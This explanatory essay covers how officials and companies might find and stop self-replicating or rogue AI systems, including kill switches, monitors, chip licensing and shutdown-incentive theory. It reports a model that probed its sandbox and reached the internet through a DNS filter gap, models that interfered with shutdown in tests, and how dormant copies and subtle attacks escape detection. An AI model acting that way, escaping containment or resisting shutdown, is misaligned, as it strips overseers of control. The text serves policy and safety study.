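Small models avoid the shortage of accelerators, but they are easier to stop if each copy has to run on several devices at once. Suppose a copy is spread over 15 television boxes and stops if any one of them is lost. Defenders then need to clean only one of its boxes to stop it, whereas they would have to remove every one of 20 separate copies to eliminate them. If defenders clean 10 percent of all infected boxes each day, the chance that all 15 survive the day is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent, so nearly four in five copies would lose a box daily. A copy could recover by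 finding a replacement box, but repairs would take time away from spreading.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who helped analyze the 2016 Mirai botnet, doubted that a real AI botnet would put a whole model on each device. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he expected each device to run something more like a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Many devices would then depend on a smaller number of machines, as in Guan and colleagues' experiment.

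Mirai spread through routers and cameras, and internet providers helped contain it by notifying infected customers and restricting their connections to a short list of safe sites. This raised *d* without anyone visiting a house. Britain has since banned easily guessed default passwords on such devices, which lowers *K*. Anthropic recommended both measures, but its researchers also advised preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay", according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

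An agent may not need to copy a model to spread. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents made of a few text files and a freely available harness, which call a model running on somebody else's machines. Such an agent can copy itself in well under a second, so limits on hardware and traffic hardly affect it. But unless the copies can switch to a private server, the companies whose models they call could close all their accounts in one afternoon. That would be more like the Emotet takedown than Conficker's long survival.

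### Judging whether any copy is left

In the example with 1,000 copies and 20 percent removed each day, the equation gives an average of one copy on day 82. The actual number varies by chance. If each copy multiplies or disappears at random at the given rates, there is about a 32 percent chance that at least one is left that day. That chance doesn't fall to 5 percent until about day 105. The officials can't count the copies directly, so they have to judge from what they see, which by then is probably nothing.

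Silence is evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the officials would be to notice a copy if there were one. Suppose they start with a 30 percent probability that a copy survives, and that in any week they have a 20 percent chance of noticing one that is active. An active copy would stay unnoticed for ten weeks with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a copy survives after ten quiet weeks is

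(0.3 × 0.107) / (0.3 × 0.107 + 0.7) ≈ 0.044

or about 4 percent. To get below 1 percent would take 17 quiet weeks.

A dormant file, such as one on a drive in a drawer, draws no noticeable power, answers no requests and sends nothing over a network. Ten quiet weeks are therefore just as likely whether or not the file exists, so the estimated chance that it exists stays at 30 percent, even after ten years.

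| Quiet weeks | Active copy, 20% weekly chance of noticing | Active copy, 5% weekly chance of noticing | Dormant file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 12% | 25% | 30% |
| 10 | 4% | 20% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 13% | 30% |

Officials will rarely know whether they are looking for an active copy or a dormant file. If the 30 percent chance that a copy remains is divided equally between the two, ten quiet weeks reduce it only to about 19 percent, and more waiting cannot bring it below about 18 percent.

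The calculation also assumes that every week brings a fresh 20 percent chance of finding a copy. But a copy may go unnoticed in the first week because it is on a machine that nobody monitors, and then it will probably go unnoticed in the tenth week too. The 5 percent column may be more accurate for a copy that keeps its activity low.

Emotet was quiet for about 41 weeks. With the same starting figures, an official would have put the probability of an active copy at less than one in 20,000 just before it returned. That estimate could have been correct, but the threat came from people who could restart the program, and inactivity on the infected machines was no evidence about what those people would do.

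To learn about dormant files, officials have to investigate people and records. They can compare the developer's logs of who downloaded the weights with the drives they have recovered, and question employees under oath. If the weights were always encrypted, officials can try to establish whether anyone kept the key. Any of these steps can raise or lower the 30 percent estimate. For an open-weight model, the probability that a file survives somewhere is practically 100 percent from the start, so officials can only investigate whether anyone is running it, or whether a particular agent's notes and instructions still exist.

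Monitoring therefore has to continue after the last known copy is gone. If someone restarts a dormant file, the officials have a 20 percent chance of noticing it each week, so finding it takes about five weeks on average. In that time, a copy that doubles every five days becomes 128 copies. The officials would probably notice sooner because more copies are easier to detect, but they would have to start the removal again with many machines to find instead of one.

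## Acting on every machine at once

If officials can't find the last copies of an AI system, they could in theory disable every computer that might be running one, or cut the connections between all those computers. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who said that stopping an AI system in one building could be trivially easy, has studied these worldwide measures. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" for dealing with a rogue AI.

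Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three options the US government might use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, if a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The options were exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialized AI programs to fight the rogue one. None seemed likely to work reliably.

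Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers. The paper also excludes strikes on computing sites and power plants, because a brief first look suggested that they would be hard to extend worldwide. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore apply to a system that has already spread widely. Where officials can identify specific targets, Vermeer thought a local measure would probably be better than any nuclear option.

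### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden voltages in wires and other metal on the ground below. The fastest part of the pulse does the most damage to electronics. A slower part drives currents through long power lines and can wreck the grid.

At full strength, the fast part reaches about 50,000 volts per meter. A piece of metal one centimeter long would pick up about 500 volts, which could destroy small components in many devices. Longer wires pick up more. Above a certain explosive power, a stronger bomb hardly increases the field on the ground.

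Buildings weaken the pulse because metal in their walls reflects and absorbs much of it. A windowless building with metal siding provides 20 decibels of shielding, which reduces the field inside to a tenth of its outdoor strength and would reduce the 500 volts to 50. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Modern electronics often have some protection against static shocks, which also helps against the pulse. Vermeer suspected that the buildings that hold large computing facilities might shield their contents especially well. The servers that officials wanted to destroy could therefore be in less danger than a laptop outdoors.

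The pulse also weakens with distance from the point directly below the explosion. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area gets less than half the full strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Kentucky, gets more than three-quarters. Dividing larger areas by that figure gives the number of explosions needed:

- contiguous United States: 8 million ÷ 100,000 = 80
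- a tenth of the world's land: 15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150

Vermeer estimated the area from a published chart and gave a range of 50 to 100 explosions for the United States. The true number is probably near the top of that range, because circles must overlap to leave no gaps. The explosions also could not all happen at once. Each disturbs the atmosphere, which must recover before the next can produce a strong pulse, and Vermeer did not know how long that would take. An AI system that noticed the first explosions might use the time to copy itself elsewhere. Even 150 explosions would leave nine-tenths of the world's land without a strong pulse.

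Vermeer listed four assumptions that must all hold for such an attack to make sense. The pulse would have to disable enough of the equipment, which nobody can confirm without setting one off. The United States would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. The attack would have to harm the AI more than the people fighting it, who also depend on electricity and telephones. Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from striking back.

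The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure, and to those countries the attack would look like the start of a nuclear war. American officials would have to convince Russia and China in advance that the explosions over their territory were aimed at a computer program. Vermeer thought it might be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially if the effect had to be worldwide.

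The assumption about relative harm also looks doubtful, because large data centers have their own generators. If a pulse wrecked the grid but left shielded servers working, those servers would run on diesel power while most homes had no electricity. A drive in a drawer with no cables attached has little metal to pick up the pulse and would probably survive.

### Shutting down the internet

Law professor Thinh Nguyen said that shutting down the whole internet would be the only guaranteed way to stop an agent that can change models. Vermeer's analysis suggests that nobody could do this quickly. By Vermeer's figure, the internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which exchange traffic by agreement. No company or government runs all of it, and engineers designed it to keep working when parts fail.

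| Part of the internet | What it does | Who would have to cooperate | Why a shutdown would be incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach | Nearly all the largest backbone companies, most of them probably outside the United States | A capable system might find routes through smaller and private networks |
| Naming (DNS) | Looks up the numerical address of a named computer | The 12 organizations that run the central directory | Many networks keep their own copies, and software can use numerical addresses directly |
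| Physical connections | Cables, satellites and exchange points carry the traffic | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private cables and satellite links would remain |

Naming may be the easiest of these to disrupt, because nine of the 12 organizations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the naming system, which Vermeer called "a solution to a human problem", exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers. A capable AI might easily do without it.

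Disconnecting the cables would be more thorough but much slower. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Vermeer judged it physically impossible to disconnect all of them in time. Disconnecting the busiest could still severely slow traffic between continents, which would hinder a large model more than a small agent. Over a 20-megabit-per-second satellite link, Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take about a week to transfer, while an agent made of a few text files would take moments.

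Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the system. Copies already installed would keep running, and those in robots or factory controllers could keep acting. Officials would have to remove them by other means and organize the work without the internet. A shutdown would slow the growth in copies, but it would probably also slow their removal.

In the example with 1,000 copies, a team that removed 20 percent a day needed about 82 days. If a shutdown stopped all copying but cut the team's removal rate to 2 percent a day, it would need about 342 days. The shutdown would save time only if the team could still remove more than about 8 percent a day without the internet. A shutdown would help more if copies were being made faster than the team could remove them, because even slow removal reduces the number once copying stops.

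Throughout those weeks or months, the rest of society would also be without the internet. Banks, traffic control, emergency services and power plant control systems rely on it to some extent. The Amazon failure of October 2025 began in one region and disrupted thousands of organizations within a day.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer considered specialized AI tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, though still highly speculative. One kind would spread to as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would search for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. These tools could use entire data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But they would need considerable freedom to compete with it, and too much freedom might produce a second rogue AI.

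### What officials wanted in a simulated crisis

RAND has also tested how people with government experience might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in the spring of 2025. The 50 participants played members of a National Security Council committee that advises the president. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts.

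The scenario, called Robot Insurgency, began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They had not communicated with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

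Participants in all four exercises first wanted to know who had attacked. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent China from moving against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The government could not easily do both, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruined its chances of responding effectively in the second. Participants also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

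Participants then had to decide what to switch off. They doubted that the government could shut down all the affected kinds of machines, and asked how it could shut down only the most dangerous ones. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug before the agents reached it. None existed, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which names whole industries, such as energy and health care. They also pointed out that private companies, some of them foreign, make and run most of these machines, so officials would need their cooperation.

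Participants' ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two exercises, they discussed what to tell the public but did not agree on an answer. Some thought the government might have to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, which is close to the advice about throwing computers out of windows. Others objected that people could destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

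Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. That view partly reflects the scenario, since RAND had decided in advance that the agents would spread. The exercises are better evidence that officials would lack reliable communications, a plan for selective shutdowns, and a prepared way to talk to China in the first hours. RAND has continued to use this kind of exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members.

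### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Governments might not have to hunt for copies of a dangerous system if they could stop it before its training finished. A training project is an easier target than a finished model because its site is hard to hide. In TIME magazine in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him as saying that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

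Hendrycks and colleagues, who also proposed tracking chips, expected states to threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. They reasoned that a state that built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might dominate all the others if it kept control of the AI and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin.

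They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They also recommended that states agree on how the pressure would increase, so that nobody mistook a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Their example has five levels:

1. spying on the developer
2. covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them
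4. physical attacks on those data centers or power plants
5. attacks on many data centers, or threats against targets unrelated to AI

"Superintelligence Strategy" says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. In case they happen, it recommends building large AI data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. It also calls for inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from sites that only serve ordinary customers, so that states can leave those sites alone.

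Destroying a training site only delays the next model. A delay of a year or two may matter a great deal to a state that fears what a rival is about to build, but it would not help a regulator who needs to stop a system already in use.

### Whether the threat would work

Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, pointed out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that states could draw the line at large numbers of AI systems designing their own successors without human researchers. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that this process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks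 and Khoja said that it would take months to years according to most projections.

MIRI also saw timing as crucial, because deterrence requires a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late. If the process takes a year, inspectors and spies may notice it. If it takes two weeks, outsiders would have to set the limit much earlier, when the danger is harder to prove.

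Writers also disagree about whether a vague threat can deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja noted that American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly what would provoke them, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. Wildeford and Delaney drew the opposite lesson from a similar American warning. They argued that sabotaging an American AI project would risk nuclear retaliation, so China's leaders might prefer to accept American dominance. Such warnings could therefore deter rivals from stopping a dangerous AI project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) added that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who has not heard of it.

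Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quoted in their reply. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or continues and is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. This is a strong objection to covert sabotage, which may leave the hardware intact. It is weaker against a physical attack, which also destroys a data center that the state could have kept for other work if it had stopped.

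A simple calculation shows how much depends on the odds. Suppose the data center is worth $200 billion, success would be worth *V*, and sabotage would work with probability *s* and destroy the site. Ignoring other costs, continuing pays on average if

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *s* × $200 billion.

The state should continue only if success is worth more than $1.8 trillion when *s* is 0.9, or more than $200 billion when *s* is 0.5. A government that expected superintelligence to bring world dominance would probably value it at far more than either figure, so losing a data center alone would be unlikely to deter it. Rivals would have to threaten something larger, which would raise the risk of war.

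Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also argued that critics were blaming deterrence for the dangers of the race itself, because frightened states might attack one another anyway. *Against racing to AGI* agreed that a race also raises the risk of escalation. But it warned that a long standoff might encourage states to build AI systems that favor their own side and police its rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power.

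Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argued in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should instead make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' military uses of AI, rather than try to win the AI race or restrict it. An enemy would then gain less by attacking a data center, but the US government might also find it harder to shut the industry down in an emergency.

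### What the Gulf strikes add

When these critics wrote in 2025, nobody had tested how the owner of a large AI project would react to missiles. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 provided some evidence. Jabbour (2026) of the World Economic Forum described the attacks as the first in modern conflict to explicitly target very large commercial data centers. Iranian state media called them blows to "the enemy's technological infrastructure".

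Wildeford and Delaney had written that the world regarded missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale". That no longer holds in wartime. But Iran was already at war and retaliating for airstrikes, and there is no sign that it was trying to prevent superintelligence. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of whether China or the United States would bomb the other's data centers in peacetime.

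The attacks are better evidence of what threats achieve. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued that Iran chose its targets to create hesitation about the UAE's AI projects, and that it failed. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. The video included a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Work on the campus continued, with extra protection for workers at the height of the war, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

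The UAE has instead reconsidered the design, according to six people cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The original plan was for a single 10-square-mile campus. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster that will use 1 gigawatt, is expected to stay where it is, with some protection against air attack. The remaining 4 gigawatts will probably go to sites around the country. Officials are considering putting some of these sites underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes equipment to shoot down or jam drones.

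None of this is final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to approving a new plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

Construction time and cooling may limit how much goes underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that burying a data center could make construction take three to five times as long, and that cooling the largest supercomputers would be especially difficult. The cost of the building may be less of an obstacle. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* put an underground concrete shelter the size of a Manhattan city block at about $200 million, before power, cooling and servers. That is twice the cost of building above ground, but less than 1 percent of the budget for Stargate UAE's first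 phase. A 1-gigawatt cluster would, however, need much more space than one block.

Spreading out across more sites is simpler, and businesses began doing it soon after the attacks. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors and analysts expected companies to store data in more places, which would benefit Europe, and thought the UAE might look for sites abroad. Dispersal works better for serving models than for training them. Stargate UAE is largely meant to connect Emirati agencies and businesses to advanced models, so the country may lose little by dividing the work among several sites.

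These plans support Wildeford and Delaney's prediction that a state under threat could move, disperse or bury its AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected states to be tempted to do this, and wanted them to agree not to protect their largest projects this way, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. The UAE is now planning such protection to defend an expensive investment and reassure foreign partners, and it would be hard to ask a country that has just been bombed to leave its data centers exposed.

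Protecting the hardware against an enemy also makes it harder for anyone else to force a shutdown from outside. One person told Reuters that the new design would probably include more backup power and cooling, which would keep the computers running after a utility cut them off. An operator could still stop the system from a control room, even if the servers were inside a mountain.

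## Building a way to stop the system before it is needed

An operator can stop an AI system from a control room only if someone has already built the switch, connected it to the right machines and decided who may use it. Such shutdown mechanisms differ in what they can stop, how fast they act and who could misuse them. OpenAI has the best documented one, which it announced seven weeks after an automatic shutdown failed in a real incident.

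### How OpenAI stops a running job

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI was training a research model to find obscure information offline, in an environment OpenAI believed had no internet access. When ordinary searches failed, the model began probing the network restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A filter blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, but the model reached the chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's naming system. It tested the connection with a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task.

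OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes confusion about whether to stop it at all. In Palisade's experiment, a Qwen model copied itself to three machines in succession in about two and a half hours.

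OpenAI had a safety case for its training, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk was acceptable. It relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could reach the internet, and although the assumption about monitoring was correct, an alert does not stop anything by itself.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. This was its second pause in three months. In August it had stopped some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had used its own AI agents to attack the few services, such as logging, that still connected its training systems to the outside. The agents found weaknesses in almost every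 one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training of the most advanced models now runs without internet access.

On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Each job gets an identification number when it starts and sends that number with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model on accelerators, checks the number with Control Room before responding. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, every engine refuses its requests, whichever model they are for. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output ends within 35 seconds of the decision. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) traces the delay to a cache, a store of recent answers that helps the system handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to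 zero.

The check is in the engines because researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it constantly, so an ordinary bug could make a stop that depended on that code fail. If Control Room breaks down or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests, which engineers call failing closed. A saboteur could exploit this to halt OpenAI's research, but that would delay the company's work without letting a model escape its control. An engine running without the permission check would be more dangerous. OpenAI says it continually searches its systems for such engines, Diario TI reported.

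The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. If the September alert had sent the order automatically, the model's output would have ended less than 16 minutes after the break-out instead of about two and three-quarter hours after it. A person deciding whether to send the order could take longer. Under the rule for the most serious alerts, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A stop after the full 30 minutes would come about 46 minutes after the break-out. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, so the time taken to decide matters much more than the last 35 seconds.

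The alarm is also the expensive part. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every word or piece of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this uses about 20 percent as much computing as the monitored models themselves. A company that spent $1 billion a year running such models would spend about another $200 million monitoring them.

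Control Room cuts off a job's access to models, but the job's own program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* pointed out. A file transfer that an agent had already started might finish. Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI says it can quickly withdraw models from its public services by other means, but has not said how quickly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Once staff begin using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A delay in stopping the model could then do more harm than in a closed test environment, so OpenAI relies more at that stage on the model's training and on live monitoring.

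### What other companies have prepared

Anthropic has concentrated on whether its monitors can spot sabotage. Axios reported that the company tested the monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks, showing each to the monitor ten times. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. Anthropic described this as catching 50 percent, which counts an attack as caught if the monitor noticed it at least once in ten tries. But a real attack may happen only once, and the chance of catching a randomly chosen attack on a single try was between 23 and 47 percent, depending on how often the monitor noticed those 12. Anthropic deliberately made the attacks difficult, and the model dates from February 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how often its current monitoring would miss a clumsy attack.

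Salesforce sells an Agent Kill Switch to companies that deploy agents. It can halt a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account, and it blocks the passwords the agent needs. This suits the airline with the chatbot, because the airline has no access to the machines that run the model. It would work less well for the invented firm whose agent had created passwords that nobody knew about.

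A switch is of little use unless someone has decided when to use it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has also covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down.

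OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a promise that has already come close to a test: the company will halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, that level includes a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) noted that the promise is voluntary. On August 7, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level. It left many jobs paused and put its largest planned training run on hold, but continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter controls. That could count as keeping the promise or bending it, because OpenAI had said only that Astra "may" be at the critical level and was writing the new safeguards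 while this work continued.

A few days before OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause as long as its existing safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It later delayed training new models by six weeks, and said that no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI has complained that it must make such choices without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. Its leaders have proposed common standards that would require a company to demonstrate its safeguards each time its models passed a set level of ability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

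### Limits built into chips

A developer cannot halt copies on machines outside its control, but a stop built into the accelerators might halt them. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating license. The license would carry an electronic signature that only the issuer could produce, and the chip would stop working once the license expired. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described a faster version to Hall, in which each chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

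With such a chip, officials could stop a machine without knowing where it is. They have to know where to send a stop command, but a license expires wherever the chip is, and an owner who wanted to keep the machine running would have to come forward and ask for a renewal. This would work even for an open-weight model whose developer does not know who runs it.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, gave a different reason in a speech in September 2025. He said most safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that people can pull the plug. Ho wanted the hardware itself to guarantee this because "the models are really devious", according to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*. A circuit that checks a signature is harder for a model to alter than a program on the same machine, though the machine's owner might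 still tamper with it.

A shorter license lets officials stop chips sooner but makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If every license lasts 30 days and officials stop renewing them at a random moment, a given chip will run for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. Copies of a system that double in number every five days would multiply eightfold in 15 days. If chips instead need a new signal every minute, the average wait is 30 seconds, but any break in communications longer than a minute also stops them. Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region had an outage of more than 14 hours in October 2025, which could have switched off accelerators around the world if the licensing service had depended on that region.

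Under remote disabling, a chip runs until it receives a stop command. Unlike a licensed chip, it tolerates a broken connection, but this means anyone can keep it running by keeping it offline. Someone who stole the issuer's secret signing key could keep forbidden chips running under a licensing system, or shut down other people's chips under remote disabling.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the accelerators used for AI, rejects both designs. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read private messages. The government abandoned the chip after researchers found weaknesses in it. Reber accepted features such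 as remotely erasing a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier to explain suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China.

The objection applies most clearly to a secret switch. Buyers could inspect a published licensing scheme and decide whether to accept it, but they would still depend on whoever held the key. When the American government restricted access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, British customers lost two models but could turn to others. If that government controlled the licenses for their accelerators, it could stop every model they ran on those chips. Foreign buyers might well prefer Chinese chips, which would leave more machines outside the scheme.

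Officials would also struggle to use chip licenses selectively. To stop only the dangerous system, they would need to know which chips run it, which requires the search that licensing was meant to avoid. If they refused all renewals instead, they would also stop weather forecasts and hospital software.

None of this was close to general use in late 2026. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the Center for a New American Security thought they would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them. Chips already sold would have no such limit unless their makers could add it through firmware. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software that lets data center owners monitor their chips, and repeated that the chips contained no kill switch. The main kill-switch bills in Congress put the duty on AI companies rather than chipmakers. The Chip Security Act,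 as introduced in May 2025, covered checking the location of exported chips, not turning them off.

| Stop | What it reaches | How fast it acts | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Room | Model output in OpenAI's research systems | Within 35 seconds of the order | Someone inside who can send orders or start an unconnected engine |
| Agent Kill Switch | An agent's requests and passwords, up to a whole company account | On an operator's command | The customer's own administrators, or someone with their passwords |
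| One-minute signal to chips | Every chip built to need it | About a minute | The authority that sends the signal, or anyone who can block it |
| 30-day chip license | Every chip built to need it | Up to 30 days | The issuer, or a thief who forges renewals |
| Remote disabling of chips | Chips that are online and built to obey | Probably seconds | The holder of the key, including a thief |

### Why a system might act to stay on

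The window maxim fits a passive machine such as a laptop, which does nothing to avoid the fall, but an AI agent can act on what it knows about its own off switch. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care.

The robot chooses the actions it expects to lead to the most wins, and it can't win any games while it is off. Actions that keep it running therefore score higher, even if it has no survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to most other goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and summed up the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

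Suppose this robot delivers the coffee 95 percent of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. Disabling the switch raises that to 95 percent. If the robot's goal counts only coffee, that goal gives it no reason to leave the switch working.

The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead, knows about the switch and can affect it. A program that translates one sentence and then ends gains nothing by staying on. Designers can also add terms to the goal, such as a heavy penalty for touching the switch. But the system could then gain by persuading people not to press the switch, or by working out of sight, and the designers would have to anticipate each of these strategies.

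In artificial tests, some current models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, while others have nearly always complied. The results depend heavily on how the instructions are worded.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell looked for a design that would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. They proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want. In their model, the machine has no goal of its own and tries to achieve whatever is best for a person, without knowing exactly what that is.

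The machine is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it intends and leave the switch within reach. The person knows whether the action would be good or bad, and presses the switch only if it would be bad. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Then the choices are worth, on average:

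- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better by 3.2, the average harm the person prevents. The switch helps the machine do its job, because the person uses it only when the machine would otherwise make a mistake.

The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it is certain that the action is good, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and even a slight cost of asking, such as a minute's delay, makes acting better. The advantage also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the action is good, and *q* the probability that the person makes the wrong choice, whether by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

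10 × *p* × (1 − *q*) − 8 × (1 − *p*) × *q*

and it beats acting at once only if *q* is less than 8(1 − *p*) / (8 + 2*p*).

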